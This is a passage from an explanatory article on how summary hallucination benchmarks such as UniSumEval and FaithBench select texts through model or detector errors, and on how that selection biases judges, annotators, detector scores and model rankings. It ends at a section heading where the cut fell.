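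Measuring this overlap requires all the candidate texts, because selection distorts it. In the earlier example with models A, B and D, the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.15 over the 1,000 candidates, but −0.60 over the 105 texts on which at least one model erred. If A handled a selected text correctly, another model must have failed on it, so A and B appear to have opposite weaknesses. Even for B and D, which often fail together, the correlation drops from 0.61 to 0.39. For the same reason, researchers could estimate how much the errors of UniSumEval's nine summarisers overlap from the judge's labels for all 1,800 candidates, but not from the human labels on its 225 texts.

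### New models tested on old models' failures

AI companies test new models on prompts that their earlier models failed. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and measured how often GPT-5.5 hallucinated on them. The errors were factual mistakes in general, not unfaithful summaries. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often.

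OpenAI explains the gap by noting that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Suppose the 23% means that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong, and that GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per response with 5% of them wrong. If errors were independent, 64% of its responses would contain at least one error. A model that made 25 claims per response with 3.85% of them wrong would still have an error in 62.5% of its responses. Similarly, a model that makes fewer errors per sentence but writes longer summaries may barely improve its hallucination rate.

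How fairly the test compares GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 depends on which models' failures OpenAI collected. If it included GPT-5.4's failures, the test favours GPT-5.5, which is outside the pool. If it used only failures from older models, both models are outside the pool and the comparison is fairer. OpenAI mentions only "prior models". Either way, the test shows how far the new model has fixed known problems, which matters to the users who complained, but it can't reveal new ones.

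OpenAI took a more informative approach twelve days later. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, on prompts representative of conversations that rely heavily on facts, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The new model improved significantly on all three. A news digest, Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, quotes the company's figures as 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions.

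The improvement was larger on the high-stakes questions than on the flagged conversations. If it had come only from testing a new model on its predecessors' failures, the opposite should have happened, so much of the improvement is probably real. This comparison is weaker than a proper control because the two sets cover different subjects. Still, builders of summary benchmarks could easily take the same precaution of reporting results on an unselected set beside a selected one.

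A table in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* shows why scores from successive models are hard to interpret when the prompts are based on earlier models' failures. The table covers nine kinds of disallowed content, with prompts that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, scores rose in eight categories and stayed the same in the ninth. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, four rose and four fell, and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, three rose and six fell, though few of those last changes were statistically significant. We would expect a single jump followed by a plateau if the prompts came from GPT-5.1's failures, but GPT-5.2 may also just have been a big improvement. Readers would need to know which models' failures went into the set to distinguish between these explanations.

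Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses a design that avoids most of this problem. To compare how coding agents misbehave, it took partly finished sessions from internal use of both GPT-5.4 Thinking and an early version of GPT-5.5, and had both models continue every session. OpenAI didn't select these sessions for failure, but the design would also work for texts selected that way. A builder who wants to compare an old summariser with a new one could select texts on which either model erred, then have both summarise all of them again.

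Rerunning the old model also shows how much its results vary when the model itself is unchanged. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking answer a sample of real conversations again, and the estimated rates of disallowed content differed from those in its original answers. The company still calls the method experimental.

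## Checking that the selected errors are real

The worked examples so far assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. A real judge sometimes marks a correct summary as wrong, so selecting texts by the errors it reports also picks up texts that were summarized correctly.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of faithful summaries, and nine models all summarise a text faithfully. If the false flags are independent, the judge passes all nine summaries with a probability of 0.97⁹, or 76%. The other 24% of such texts enter the benchmark under the "at least one" rule. Requiring two flagged summaries would cut this to 2.8%, but it would not remove mistakes that the judge repeats across summaries.

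The damage this does depends on how often the models err. If they err on 500 of 1,000 candidate texts and the judge catches every error, another 120 texts are selected by mistake and make up 19% of the benchmark. If they err on only 100, 216 texts are selected by mistake and make up 68%. A judge that was good enough for weak summarisers can therefore be too inaccurate for a benchmark built with strong ones. Using fewer models gives each text fewer chances of being wrongly flagged, but with three strong models that each err independently on 5% of texts, about a third of the selected texts would still have no real error in their summaries.

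The false flags probably aren't randomly distributed across texts either. A judge is most likely to make mistakes when it is hard to tell whether the source supports a sentence, so the filter selects doubtful cases, as Phang and colleagues' filters did.

### A second judge

Because Claude 2.1 might be an unreliable judge, Lee and colleagues had another model, Llama 3 70B, judge all 1,199 texts that qualified for UniSumEval. It confirmed 1,180 (98.4%), and the researchers suggest that any bias from relying on Claude 2.1 "may be insignificant".

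That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A judge confirms a text by flagging just one of its nine summaries, so the two judges could confirm the same text while flagging different sentences. A judge that flagged 37% of summaries at random would also confirm about 98.4% of the texts. The check also left out the 601 texts that Claude 2.1 had rejected. If Llama 3 would have flagged 95% of those too, its agreement on the selected texts means very little.

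Human annotators found a real hallucination in at least one summary for 93.3% of the 225 texts in the final benchmark, and none for the other 15. Llama 3's rejection rate suggests that it rejected only about four of the 225, so it probably accepted most of those 15.

Judges don't make their mistakes independently, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a summary. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items.

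Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and two such judges are equivalent to 1.4. The same measure gave 5.8 for human annotators, although the comparison favours people somewhat because the reference answers also came from people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the judges' accuracy would be higher on ordinary items.

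Wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on the items that all nine judges got wrong, though only 16.5% of the reference answers were contradictions. If judges of summaries tend to make the same mistake, a second judge will often confirm a false flag, making text selection less reliable.

Better judges still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula given earlier for two summarisers, when one of these judges is wrong, another will also be wrong about 60% of the time, so a second judge would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

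The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a small model adds more independent evidence. But it is wrong far more often, on about one item in three in this test. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted human labels, which seems more useful than looking for an ideal pair of judges.

### Annotators who can see the judge's answer

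The 93.3% figure is the best evidence that UniSumEval's filter worked, and it also gives a rough estimate of how often the judge wrongly flagged errors. If 6.7% of all 1,199 qualifying texts were clean, that is 80 texts. Adding the 601 rejected texts gives 681 clean texts, of which Claude 2.1 would have let in 80. That corresponds to wrongly flagging about 1.4% of faithful summaries. This rate is respectable, but it depends on the annotators having been right, and they could see Claude 2.1's verdict on each sentence while they worked.

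The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.28 to 0.63 in the trial when they saw the judge's verdict and its reason. An invented example shows that agreement can rise this way without any gain in accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences contain an error. Each annotator working alone catches 55% of the errors and wrongly marks 4% of the correct sentences, and the judge does the same. With three annotators working independently, alpha is about 0.28. If each of them instead copies the judge on a random 70% of sentences, alpha rises to 0.63, but each annotator is only as accurate as before.

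The majority vote of the three annotators gets worse when they copy the judge, even though they agree far more. It catches about 55 of the 100 errors, compared with about 57 when they work alone, and wrongly marks 29 sound sentences instead of four. Annotators working alone seldom make the same mistake, so few of their false alarms win a majority. This example ignores anything real annotators may learn from the judge's reasons, but we can't tell from the agreement figure whether they learned anything.

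Lee and colleagues reply that their annotators "do not indiscriminately accept machine labels", since they overturned about a fifth of the judge's flags and found errors that it had missed. This rules out the worst case, in which annotators accept every label. But they agreed with Claude 2.1 in 96% of their judgements, and we can't tell from the figures how often they would have agreed without seeing its answer. When Min and colleagues later had specialists relabel a sample, nearly all of the wrong labels matched the judge's.

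The attention checks were too easy to show whether annotators deferred to the machine labels in doubtful cases. Each check presented a random sentence unrelated to the source, sometimes with a machine label calling it correct. An annotator who had stopped reading would fail, but one who read carefully and deferred to the machine when unsure would pass.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of deference in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Among workers who could not see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose only 40% of the labels it had suggested. Among those who could, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. GPT-4's measured F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.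 These workers did no worse on comprehension questions, so a check for inattention would have missed the effect. The suggestions also did not save time. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking facts, so the effect on summary labels is probably smaller, but it may be just as large for the doubtful sentences.

#### Errors the judge missed

The annotators also found errors that the filter had missed. Of their 2,241 judgements that a sentence contained an error, 578 were about sentences that Claude 2.1 had passed. The results differ greatly by type of summariser.

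| Summarisers | Flags overturned | Errors found in passed sentences | Share of all errors found that the judge had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-LLM models | 17.8% | 1.8% | 7% |
| Open-weight models | 20.0% | 2.7% | 29% |
| Proprietary models | 22.5% | 2.8% | 54% |
| All | 19.3% | 2.6% | 26% |

Claude 2.1 caught nearly all of the errors that annotators found in the weakest models' summaries, but fewer than half of those in the strongest models'. Lee and colleagues think the better models' errors are subtler. The share Claude missed is probably even higher than measured, because the sentences it passed were marked as fine on the annotators' screens, which may have led them to overlook errors. Because Claude missed more of the strong models' errors, the filter favoured texts that weak models summarise wrongly and discarded some that strong models do.

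Many of the rejected texts may have had real errors in their summaries. Each rejected text had roughly 36 summary sentences. If each sentence had an independent 2.6% chance of being wrong, 61% of those texts would have at least one real error in their summaries. The true figure is likely to be lower, since errors cluster and the rejected texts were presumably easier. Nobody labelled the rejected texts, so we don't know how many had error-free summaries.

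### Faulty labels in existing benchmarks

People who clean up old benchmarks look for faulty items in much the same way that builders look for hard ones. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from fifteen popular benchmarks. They inspected every question on which at least one model contradicted the official answer, corrected the official answers that were wrong, and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions.

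On many of the benchmarks, most of the apparent model errors came from flaws in the benchmark. For SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning, so faulty questions had caused 77% of them. The share was 48% for GSM8K, another mathematics set, and 75% for TabFact, where models judge whether a table supports a statement, the closest of these tasks to checking a summary. The share was much lower, at 0% to 24%, for the three logic tests, whose questions were generated by a program.

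Keeping only the SVAMP questions that models got wrong would have produced a set of mostly bad questions. SVAMP was easy for the models, so they made few real errors. Vendrow and colleagues note that their count of bad questions is a minimum, because their method misses any bad question on which every model gives the official answer.

#### Clear cases and grey ones

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Verifying the Verifiers* for fact-checking benchmarks, some built from summaries. They collected 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 datasets, each pair with a label showing whether the document supports the statement. Four models checked every pair, and at least one contradicted the label in 40% of cases. Another model, given three different instructions, then assessed the reasoning behind those verdicts. The researchers read the 344 pairs for which the reasoning passed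 all three assessments.

| Result of human inspection | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Wrong label | 117 | 34% |
| Real model error | 68 | 20% |

Only a fifth of the inspected conflicts were real model errors. The share would have been higher without the step that kept only well-reasoned answers. The two annotators assigned to each pair agreed only 52.4% of the time in the first round and revised some of their answers in a second. Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous pairs in a set called GrayFacts, then corrected the labels of the rest and put them in ClearFacts.

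In 38% of the grey pairs, the ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect information in the document, and in 30% it came from wording that allowed more than one reading. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge. In one example, a news article refers to "United", while the statement uses "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Readers who know the nickname will accept the statement, but others may call it a hallucination.

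A benchmark that selects for errors relies on "unsupported" labels, which turned out to be less reliable than "supported" labels. After cleaning, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. In one set of news summaries, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21.

Cleaning also changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact checking, fell from second to fifth of nine. On the grey pairs alone, the reasoning model o1 scored below Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because doubtful cases were treated inconsistently in the original datasets. The way pairs were selected probably contributed too, because a pair could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had contradicted its label, and other strong models tend to contradict the same labels.

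#### Labels that missed errors

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found more faults in the other direction. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in SummEval and in QAGS-C, a smaller set of news summaries. The two models and the original label did not all agree in 41 QAGS-C cases and 242 SummEval cases. Two people reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 from SummEval.

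When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases for QAGS-C and 87% for SummEval. They accepted 43 of the 44 hallucinations that both models had reported but that were missing from the labels. When both models found no hallucination in a summary labeled as having one, the reviewers agreed with the models less often, in 27 of 40 cases. The estimated share of hallucinated summaries rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C.

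The reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons, so their verdicts may partly reflect the kind of deference that Schroeder and colleagues measured. The reviewers were also two of the paper's authors and used their own definitions of hallucination. Seo and colleagues' annotators also read a model's reasoning before deciding. The two studies differ on which labels are less reliable, but in both, people mostly agreed with the models whose reasons they had read.

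*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) uses a better design. Two experts labeled the disputed items in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the model's, and then discussed their differences. In a set of summaries called MNBM, the models contradicted 39.4% of the original labels, and the experts found 16.9% of the original labels to be wrong. The experts thus sided with the models in about 43% of the disputes, well below the 71% and 87% that Atasoy and colleagues report. The datasets and models differ, so hiding the labels may not explain the gap. But the result does confirm that some of the original labels are wrong, which is harder to establish when reviewers can see the models' labels.

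### A checking procedure

These results suggest four checks for a builder who selects texts by model error.

1. **Run a second judge on all the candidates, including the rejected ones.** Compare the two judges sentence by sentence, since agreement about whole texts is too easy to reach. Use the comparison to decide what people should read first. Dropping every text on which the judges disagree would also discard real errors that only one of them noticed.

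2. **Have people confirm at least one error in every text that is to be kept.** This costs less than full labelling. Claude 2.1 flagged 687 sentences in UniSumEval's 225 texts, about three per text, out of 8,133 sentences in all. Mix the flagged sentences with as many unflagged ones and hide the judge's verdicts, so that the annotators have to decide for themselves. If a text fails, replace it with another qualifying text from the same dataset. UniSumEval had 974 to spare, so it could easily have replaced its 15 clean texts. The published selection rate should count only confirmed texts, which would lower UniSumEval's from 67% to about 62%.

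3. **Give disputed sentences a label of their own.** If annotators still disagree after discussing a sentence, a majority vote hides the doubt without resolving it. FaithBench has labels for such grey areas. A builder can then publish a range. If a model has 10 clearly hallucinated summaries out of 100 and another six that are disputed, its hallucination rate lies between 10% and 16%. Another model at 13% is not clearly worse. Removing disputed texts altogether makes the labels cleaner but may also make the benchmark easier, as happened to SimpleQA Verified before its builders filtered it for difficulty.

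4. **Have people label a random sample of the texts that the judge passed.** The other checks concern only flagged material, so they can't reveal errors that the judge overlooked. Since UniSumEval's judge missed most in the strongest models' summaries, those are the ones to read. Three summaries for each of 60 rejected texts make 180, which would cost about $2,700 at UniSumEval's price of $15 per summary. If people find no errors in any of the 60 texts, the true share of rejected texts with an error in those summaries is probably below 5%. If they find errors in 20, the judge is missing too much, and the builder should change its instructions or replace it before selecting anything.

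The fourth check is the easiest to skip because it adds no texts to the benchmark. Vendrow et al., Seo et al. and Atasoy et al. did not inspect the items where the models agreed with the label, and Lee et al. did not have people label the texts that Claude 2.1 had rejected.

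## Selecting texts on which hallucination detectors disagree

Lee and colleagues needed a reliable judge because its mistakes let the wrong texts into UniSumEval. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead used detectors' mistakes to choose texts for *FaithBench*. They looked for source texts on which several detectors often disagreed and had people label the summaries of those texts, because they saw little value in paying people to label obvious hallucinations that software already finds.

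This rule can choose quite different texts from a rule based on summarisers' errors. If all ten summaries of a passage contain errors so blatant that every detector flags them, the passage is dropped because the detectors agree. A passage with ten faithful summaries can qualify if some detectors wrongly flag them.

### From a leaderboard to 75 passages

The passages come from Vectara's public leaderboard, and dozens of models had already summarized them. They are short, with a median of 184 words, and some were designed to mislead. One has a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, next to a sentence about *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on the album.

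The selection had five steps.

1. Bao and colleagues chose ten summarisers from eight model families: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 in two sizes (70B and 8B), Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini, Command R and Qwen2.5 7B. They preferred small, cheap models because more people use them.
2. They compared the verdicts of five detectors on the summaries. True-NLI and TrueTeacher are Google models trained for the task, and HHEM-2.1-Open is Vectara's own. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted to act as judges.
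3. They ranked the passages by how many of their ten summaries the detectors disputed, and kept the top 115, each with at least seven disputed summaries.
4. A trial with 30 summaries showed that some passages contradicted themselves and others required knowledge of European sports. Removing such passages left 80, with 800 summaries.
5. During the labelling, the annotators found more noisy passages, containing image captions or advertisements, and the researchers removed those too.

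The first version of the benchmark had 660 summaries. The version Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) published at a conference the following spring has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

Vectara's *FaithBench* (2024) kept or dropped whole passages, so all ten models summarized the same texts, but up to three summaries in ten may not have been disputed. A sample record in its repository seems to contain one of these undisputed summaries. The passage gives the film *Poseidon* a "budget" of $160 million, and Mistral 7B's summary calls this a "production budget". Every detector in the record passed the summary, but both annotators marked it as a hallucination because a film's budget may also cover distribution and advertising.

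### Unwanted, benign and questionable hallucinations

Eleven people, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, labelled the summaries. Two or three of them read each summary, selected any span that the passage did not support, and gave each span one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither supported nor common knowledge | Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly |
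| Benign | Clearly not in the passage, but acceptable to a reader with general knowledge | Tesla's Model S sells for $79,000 | Tesla makes the Model S |
| Questionable | People may disagree on whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost three hours late |

The labels are hard to apply consistently. One passage reports 77,984 confirmed "cases" in China and elsewhere in February 2020. The summary calls them cases of "the disease", which was marked unwanted. Another passage names the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film. The summary calls it a film, which was marked benign. A reader could easily infer both additions, so the different labels are hard to justify.

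Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.749 when Bao and colleagues compared only the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.679 when benign was a third class, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third class and benign counted as consistent. These figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Ding and colleagues later kept a separate label, close to benign, for claims that need outside knowledge.

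Each summary gets the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it, so one strict annotator can decide a summary's label. By this rule, 424 of the 750 summaries contain an unwanted hallucination. The number is 396 if a majority of annotators decides, as in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

### GPT-4o at 40% and at 1.5%

The first version reported unwanted hallucinations in 39.3% of GPT-4o's summaries and 44.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These percentages match 24 and 27 out of 61 passages, not the stated 66, for which the nearest possible values are 39.4% and 43.9%. Five passages may have been missing from the calculation. The published version's percentages fit its stated 75 passages, with 30 unwanted hallucinations for GPT-4o (40.0%) and 33 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (44.0%), so the discrepancy makes little practical difference.

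The small number of passages matters more. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's rate runs from about 30% to 51%, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo differ by only three passages on this measure. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote 29 summaries with no hallucination of any kind, compared with GPT-4o's 25. These results can't establish which model is more faithful.

The table compares the published rates for six of the ten models with those on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), as updated on 29 April 2025.

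| Model | Unwanted | Any of the three labels | Full leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 61.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 68.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 82.7% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 85.3% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o's rate is about 27 times as high on FaithBench as on the full leaderboard, but selection doesn't explain all of that. People labelled FaithBench, while a detector, HHEM-2.1, produced the leaderboard's figures. The leaderboard started from about 1,000 documents and scored models on the 831 that every model had summarised. A rate of 1.5% means that HHEM-2.1 flagged about 12 of GPT-4o's summaries. Yet people found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of its summaries of just 75 passages from the same source. Even if all of GPT-4o's other summaries were perfect, its rate over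 1,000 documents would be 3.0%, twice the leaderboard's figure. By the annotators' strict standard, then, selection raised the rate by a factor of 13 at most. (This assumes that GPT-4o's summaries were much the same in both places.)

Selection also narrowed the differences between models. On the leaderboard, Mistral 7B hallucinated about six times as often as GPT-4o, but on FaithBench it had only 1.7 times as many unwanted hallucinations.

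Bao and colleagues say their ranking is generally in line with the leaderboard's. In their comparison, the leaderboard places Qwen2.5 7B seventh of the ten models compared. By April 2025 it was third, although human annotators had ranked it last for unwanted hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that the leaderboard and the human labels order 16 of 45 pairs of models differently. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 22. The leaderboard may have changed between the two comparisons, but the later one gives little reason to think that the rankings agree well.

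The ranking also depends on which labels count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place on unwanted hallucinations but drops to seventh when all three labels are included, because the worst hallucination in 21% of its summaries was benign.

### Why the detectors score near 50%

FaithBench's best-known result is that most detectors score near 50% in balanced accuracy, which is what a program would get by passing every summary or flagging every summary. For this test, Bao and colleagues count unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and benign and consistent ones as acceptable.

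Some of this result follows from the selection. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so on a benchmark containing only such summaries, their accuracies average exactly 50%. Their balanced accuracies also average 50%, because exactly one detector is right on each hallucinated summary and on each acceptable one.

This average does not depend on the detectors' overall accuracy. Two detectors that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on about 10% of summaries, and their average accuracy on those summaries is still 50%.

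The result is less rigid with five detectors, because between one and four of them are right about any disputed summary. Their average accuracy on disputed summaries can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on which detectors disagreed with each other.

#### Who disagreed

The paper doesn't specify how many of the five detectors had to dissent for a summary to count as disputed. Each detector's published balanced accuracy and F1 together determine how many summaries it flagged. True-NLI flagged about 3% of the 750 summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open 7%, GPT-4o 12% and TrueTeacher 13%. Together, these four flagged at most about 35% of the summaries, even if no two flagged the same one.

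At least 70% of the summaries were disputed, however. For at least a third of the benchmark, the fifth detector, GPT-3.5-Turbo, must therefore have been the only one to flag the summary. One dissenting verdict was apparently enough, and it usually came from the detector that did worst. The published table leaves GPT-3.5-Turbo out, but in the first version it had a balanced accuracy of 44.9%, below chance. (All this assumes that the detectors gave roughly the same verdicts during selection as they did when Bao and colleagues scored them.)

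The argument about two detectors then nearly applies, with GPT-3.5-Turbo on one side and the other four detectors on the other. When GPT-3.5-Turbo alone flags a summary, the other four are right exactly when it is wrong. In the published version, the other four average 53.0% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 44.9%. The sum is about 98%, close to the 100% expected if the two sides always disagreed.

Selecting passages on which detectors disagreed also helps to explain why GPT-4o, as a detector, caught only about 16% of the hallucinated summaries. If all five detectors caught a hallucination, they agreed, so that summary did not count towards selecting its passage. The rule favoured passages whose hallucinations the better detectors had missed.

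Benchmark builders who select texts by detector disagreement should therefore publish how often each detector disagreed with the majority. If one weak detector causes most of the disagreements, the others' low scores partly reflect its inclusion. Requiring at least two detectors on each side of a disagreement would prevent this.

### Selection or real weakness?

In the published table, most detectors that took no part in the selection do not score much higher than those that did. If selection hurt only the detectors that took part, the others should score much higher. Three versions of MiniCheck score 50.1%, 52.0% and 55.2%, and two versions of AlignScore, which measures how well two texts agree, score 51.3% and 52.0%. These five average 52.1%, slightly below the four selecting detectors in the table.

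The systems with better scores use newer or more elaborate methods. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 61.2%. RAGAS, which has GPT-4o break a summary into claims and check each one, scored highest, at 62.3%.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* allows a better comparison because it tests the same detectors on three other datasets of labelled summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, with scores on the other datasets averaged. The general-purpose models all used the prompt from FaithBench's selection.

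| Detector | Helped select FaithBench? | Three other datasets | FaithBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 82.4% | 62.5% | 19.9 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 70.1% | 52.6% | 17.5 |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 65.5% | 53.3% | 12.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | No | 79.4% | 55.7% | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 81.0% | 58.3% | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78.0% | 58.8% | 19.2 |
| o3-mini | No | 80.5% | 63.3% | 17.2 |
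| AlignScore-large | No | 61.0% | 50.3% | 10.7 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | No | 65.0% | 55.0% | 10.0 |

The scores of the three selecting detectors fell by 16.5 points on average, and those of the other six by 17.2. It therefore seems that the selecting detectors were at no particular disadvantage, unlike some of the models used as filters in earlier studies. Presumably the other six tend to miss the same hallucinations as the selecting detectors.

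The drop of about 17 points doesn't measure the effect of selection alone, because the other datasets also contain different kinds of text, often with summaries by older models, and had different annotators. Isolating the effect of selection would require labelling a random sample of the leaderboard's summaries by FaithBench's rules and testing the detectors on that sample.

Another part of the same experiment suggests that the filter selected passages that are hard for detectors that read a whole summary at once, probably because the selection used verdicts on whole summaries. The researchers also had a model split each summary into separate claims and ran the detectors on those. HHEM-2.1-Open's score on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, while its average on the other datasets fell slightly, to 67.3%. Its drop from the other datasets to FaithBench therefore shrank from 17.5 points to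 0.6. TrueTeacher's drop shrank from 12.2 points to 2.5, and that of AlignScore-large, which had no part in the selection, from 10.7 to 3.2. MiniCheck-RoBERTa's drop hardly changed.

The original paper counts summaries with benign hallucinations as acceptable, which also lowers the detectors' scores. Of its 249 acceptable summaries, 74 contain a benign hallucination, which is by definition not in the passage. A detector that applied the usual strict definition perfectly would flag all 74 and get a balanced accuracy of only 85%. The later study leaves out the benign and questionable summaries and decides labels by majority. GPT-4o scores 62.5% there, compared with 56.2% in the original paper.

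Still, even the best detectors get only about 80% on ordinary datasets, which is far from reliable, and the hallucinations they miss on FaithBench are real. Of the 13 detectors whose errors Bao and colleagues break down, nine made over 70% of their mistakes by passing unwanted hallucinations as consistent. But for someone choosing a detector for everyday summaries, the 80% is probably a better guide than the near-chance results on FaithBench, at least where the summaries resemble those in the ordinary datasets.

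#### Later detectors

Detectors trained since then haven't solved FaithBench. *HAD* (2025) describes a family of detectors trained on about 90,000 examples, most of which GPT-4o made by inserting a hallucination into a correct text. The best version reached 84.6% accuracy on the summaries in HaluEval, an older benchmark, but only 57.7% balanced accuracy on FaithBench. Another version scored 44.6% on FaithBench, below chance. Hallucinations inserted on request may be easier to spot than those a model produces when asked for a faithful summary, so training on inserted hallucinations may not help much in detecting the others.

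The *HAD* results, from October 2025, appear to be the most recent published FaithBench scores for new detectors. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) tests detectors on seven datasets, but not on FaithBench. We therefore don't know how well the leading models of 2026 would do on it, and the scores of o1-mini and GPT-4o are a poor guide. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection benchmarks, treats a detector's score as a result of both the method and the benchmark, and FaithBench is a clear example of this.

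### FaithJudge and the advantage of labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, the method with the highest score on FaithBench. To judge a summary, a model receives the other nine summaries of the same passage, with human annotations that mark the hallucinated words, the related parts of the passage and the label. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It detected 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries. Without the annotated examples, o3-mini's best score was 68.8%.

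This is a much easier task than the one the other detectors faced. Models often get the same detail in a passage wrong, and on average nearly five of the nine examples contain an unwanted hallucination. If one example puts the song "Hourglass" on James Taylor's album and an annotator has marked the mistake, the judge only has to recognise the same mistake in another summary. The examples also show how strict the annotators were, which would help with a case like "production budget". The number of bad summaries among the nine helps too, because a passage that misled eight models probably misled others.

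A detector in ordinary use has none of this help, since nobody has labelled nine summaries of the document a user has just uploaded. Comparing the 84.0% with RAGAS's 62.3% therefore doesn't show that detection has improved by 22 points. The 84.0% also excludes the 151 benign and questionable summaries. In a separate test that counted those as hallucinated, FaithJudge scored 77.6% and the same model without examples scored 65.2%.

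The judge also has to be good enough to use the examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.8% with the examples and 60.9% with its best prompt without them, while GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 79.5%.

FaithJudge is better suited to scoring new summarisers on a fixed set of passages. People label the first ten summaries of each passage, and the judge reuses this small, expensive set of labels to assess summaries by later models. Its ranking of FaithBench's ten summarisers differs from the human ranking on six pairs, compared with 16 for the old leaderboard, but it tends to miss hallucinations by the weaker models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

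On 72 of FaithBench's passages, FaithJudge found hallucinations in 29 of GPT-4o's summaries (40%) and 32 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's (44%), the same as the human rates for unwanted hallucinations. It found them in 18 summaries (25%) by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well be more faithful than GPT-4o, but it also has an advantage because its summaries weren't used to choose the passages.

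## Keeping the set varied and relating it to ordinary use

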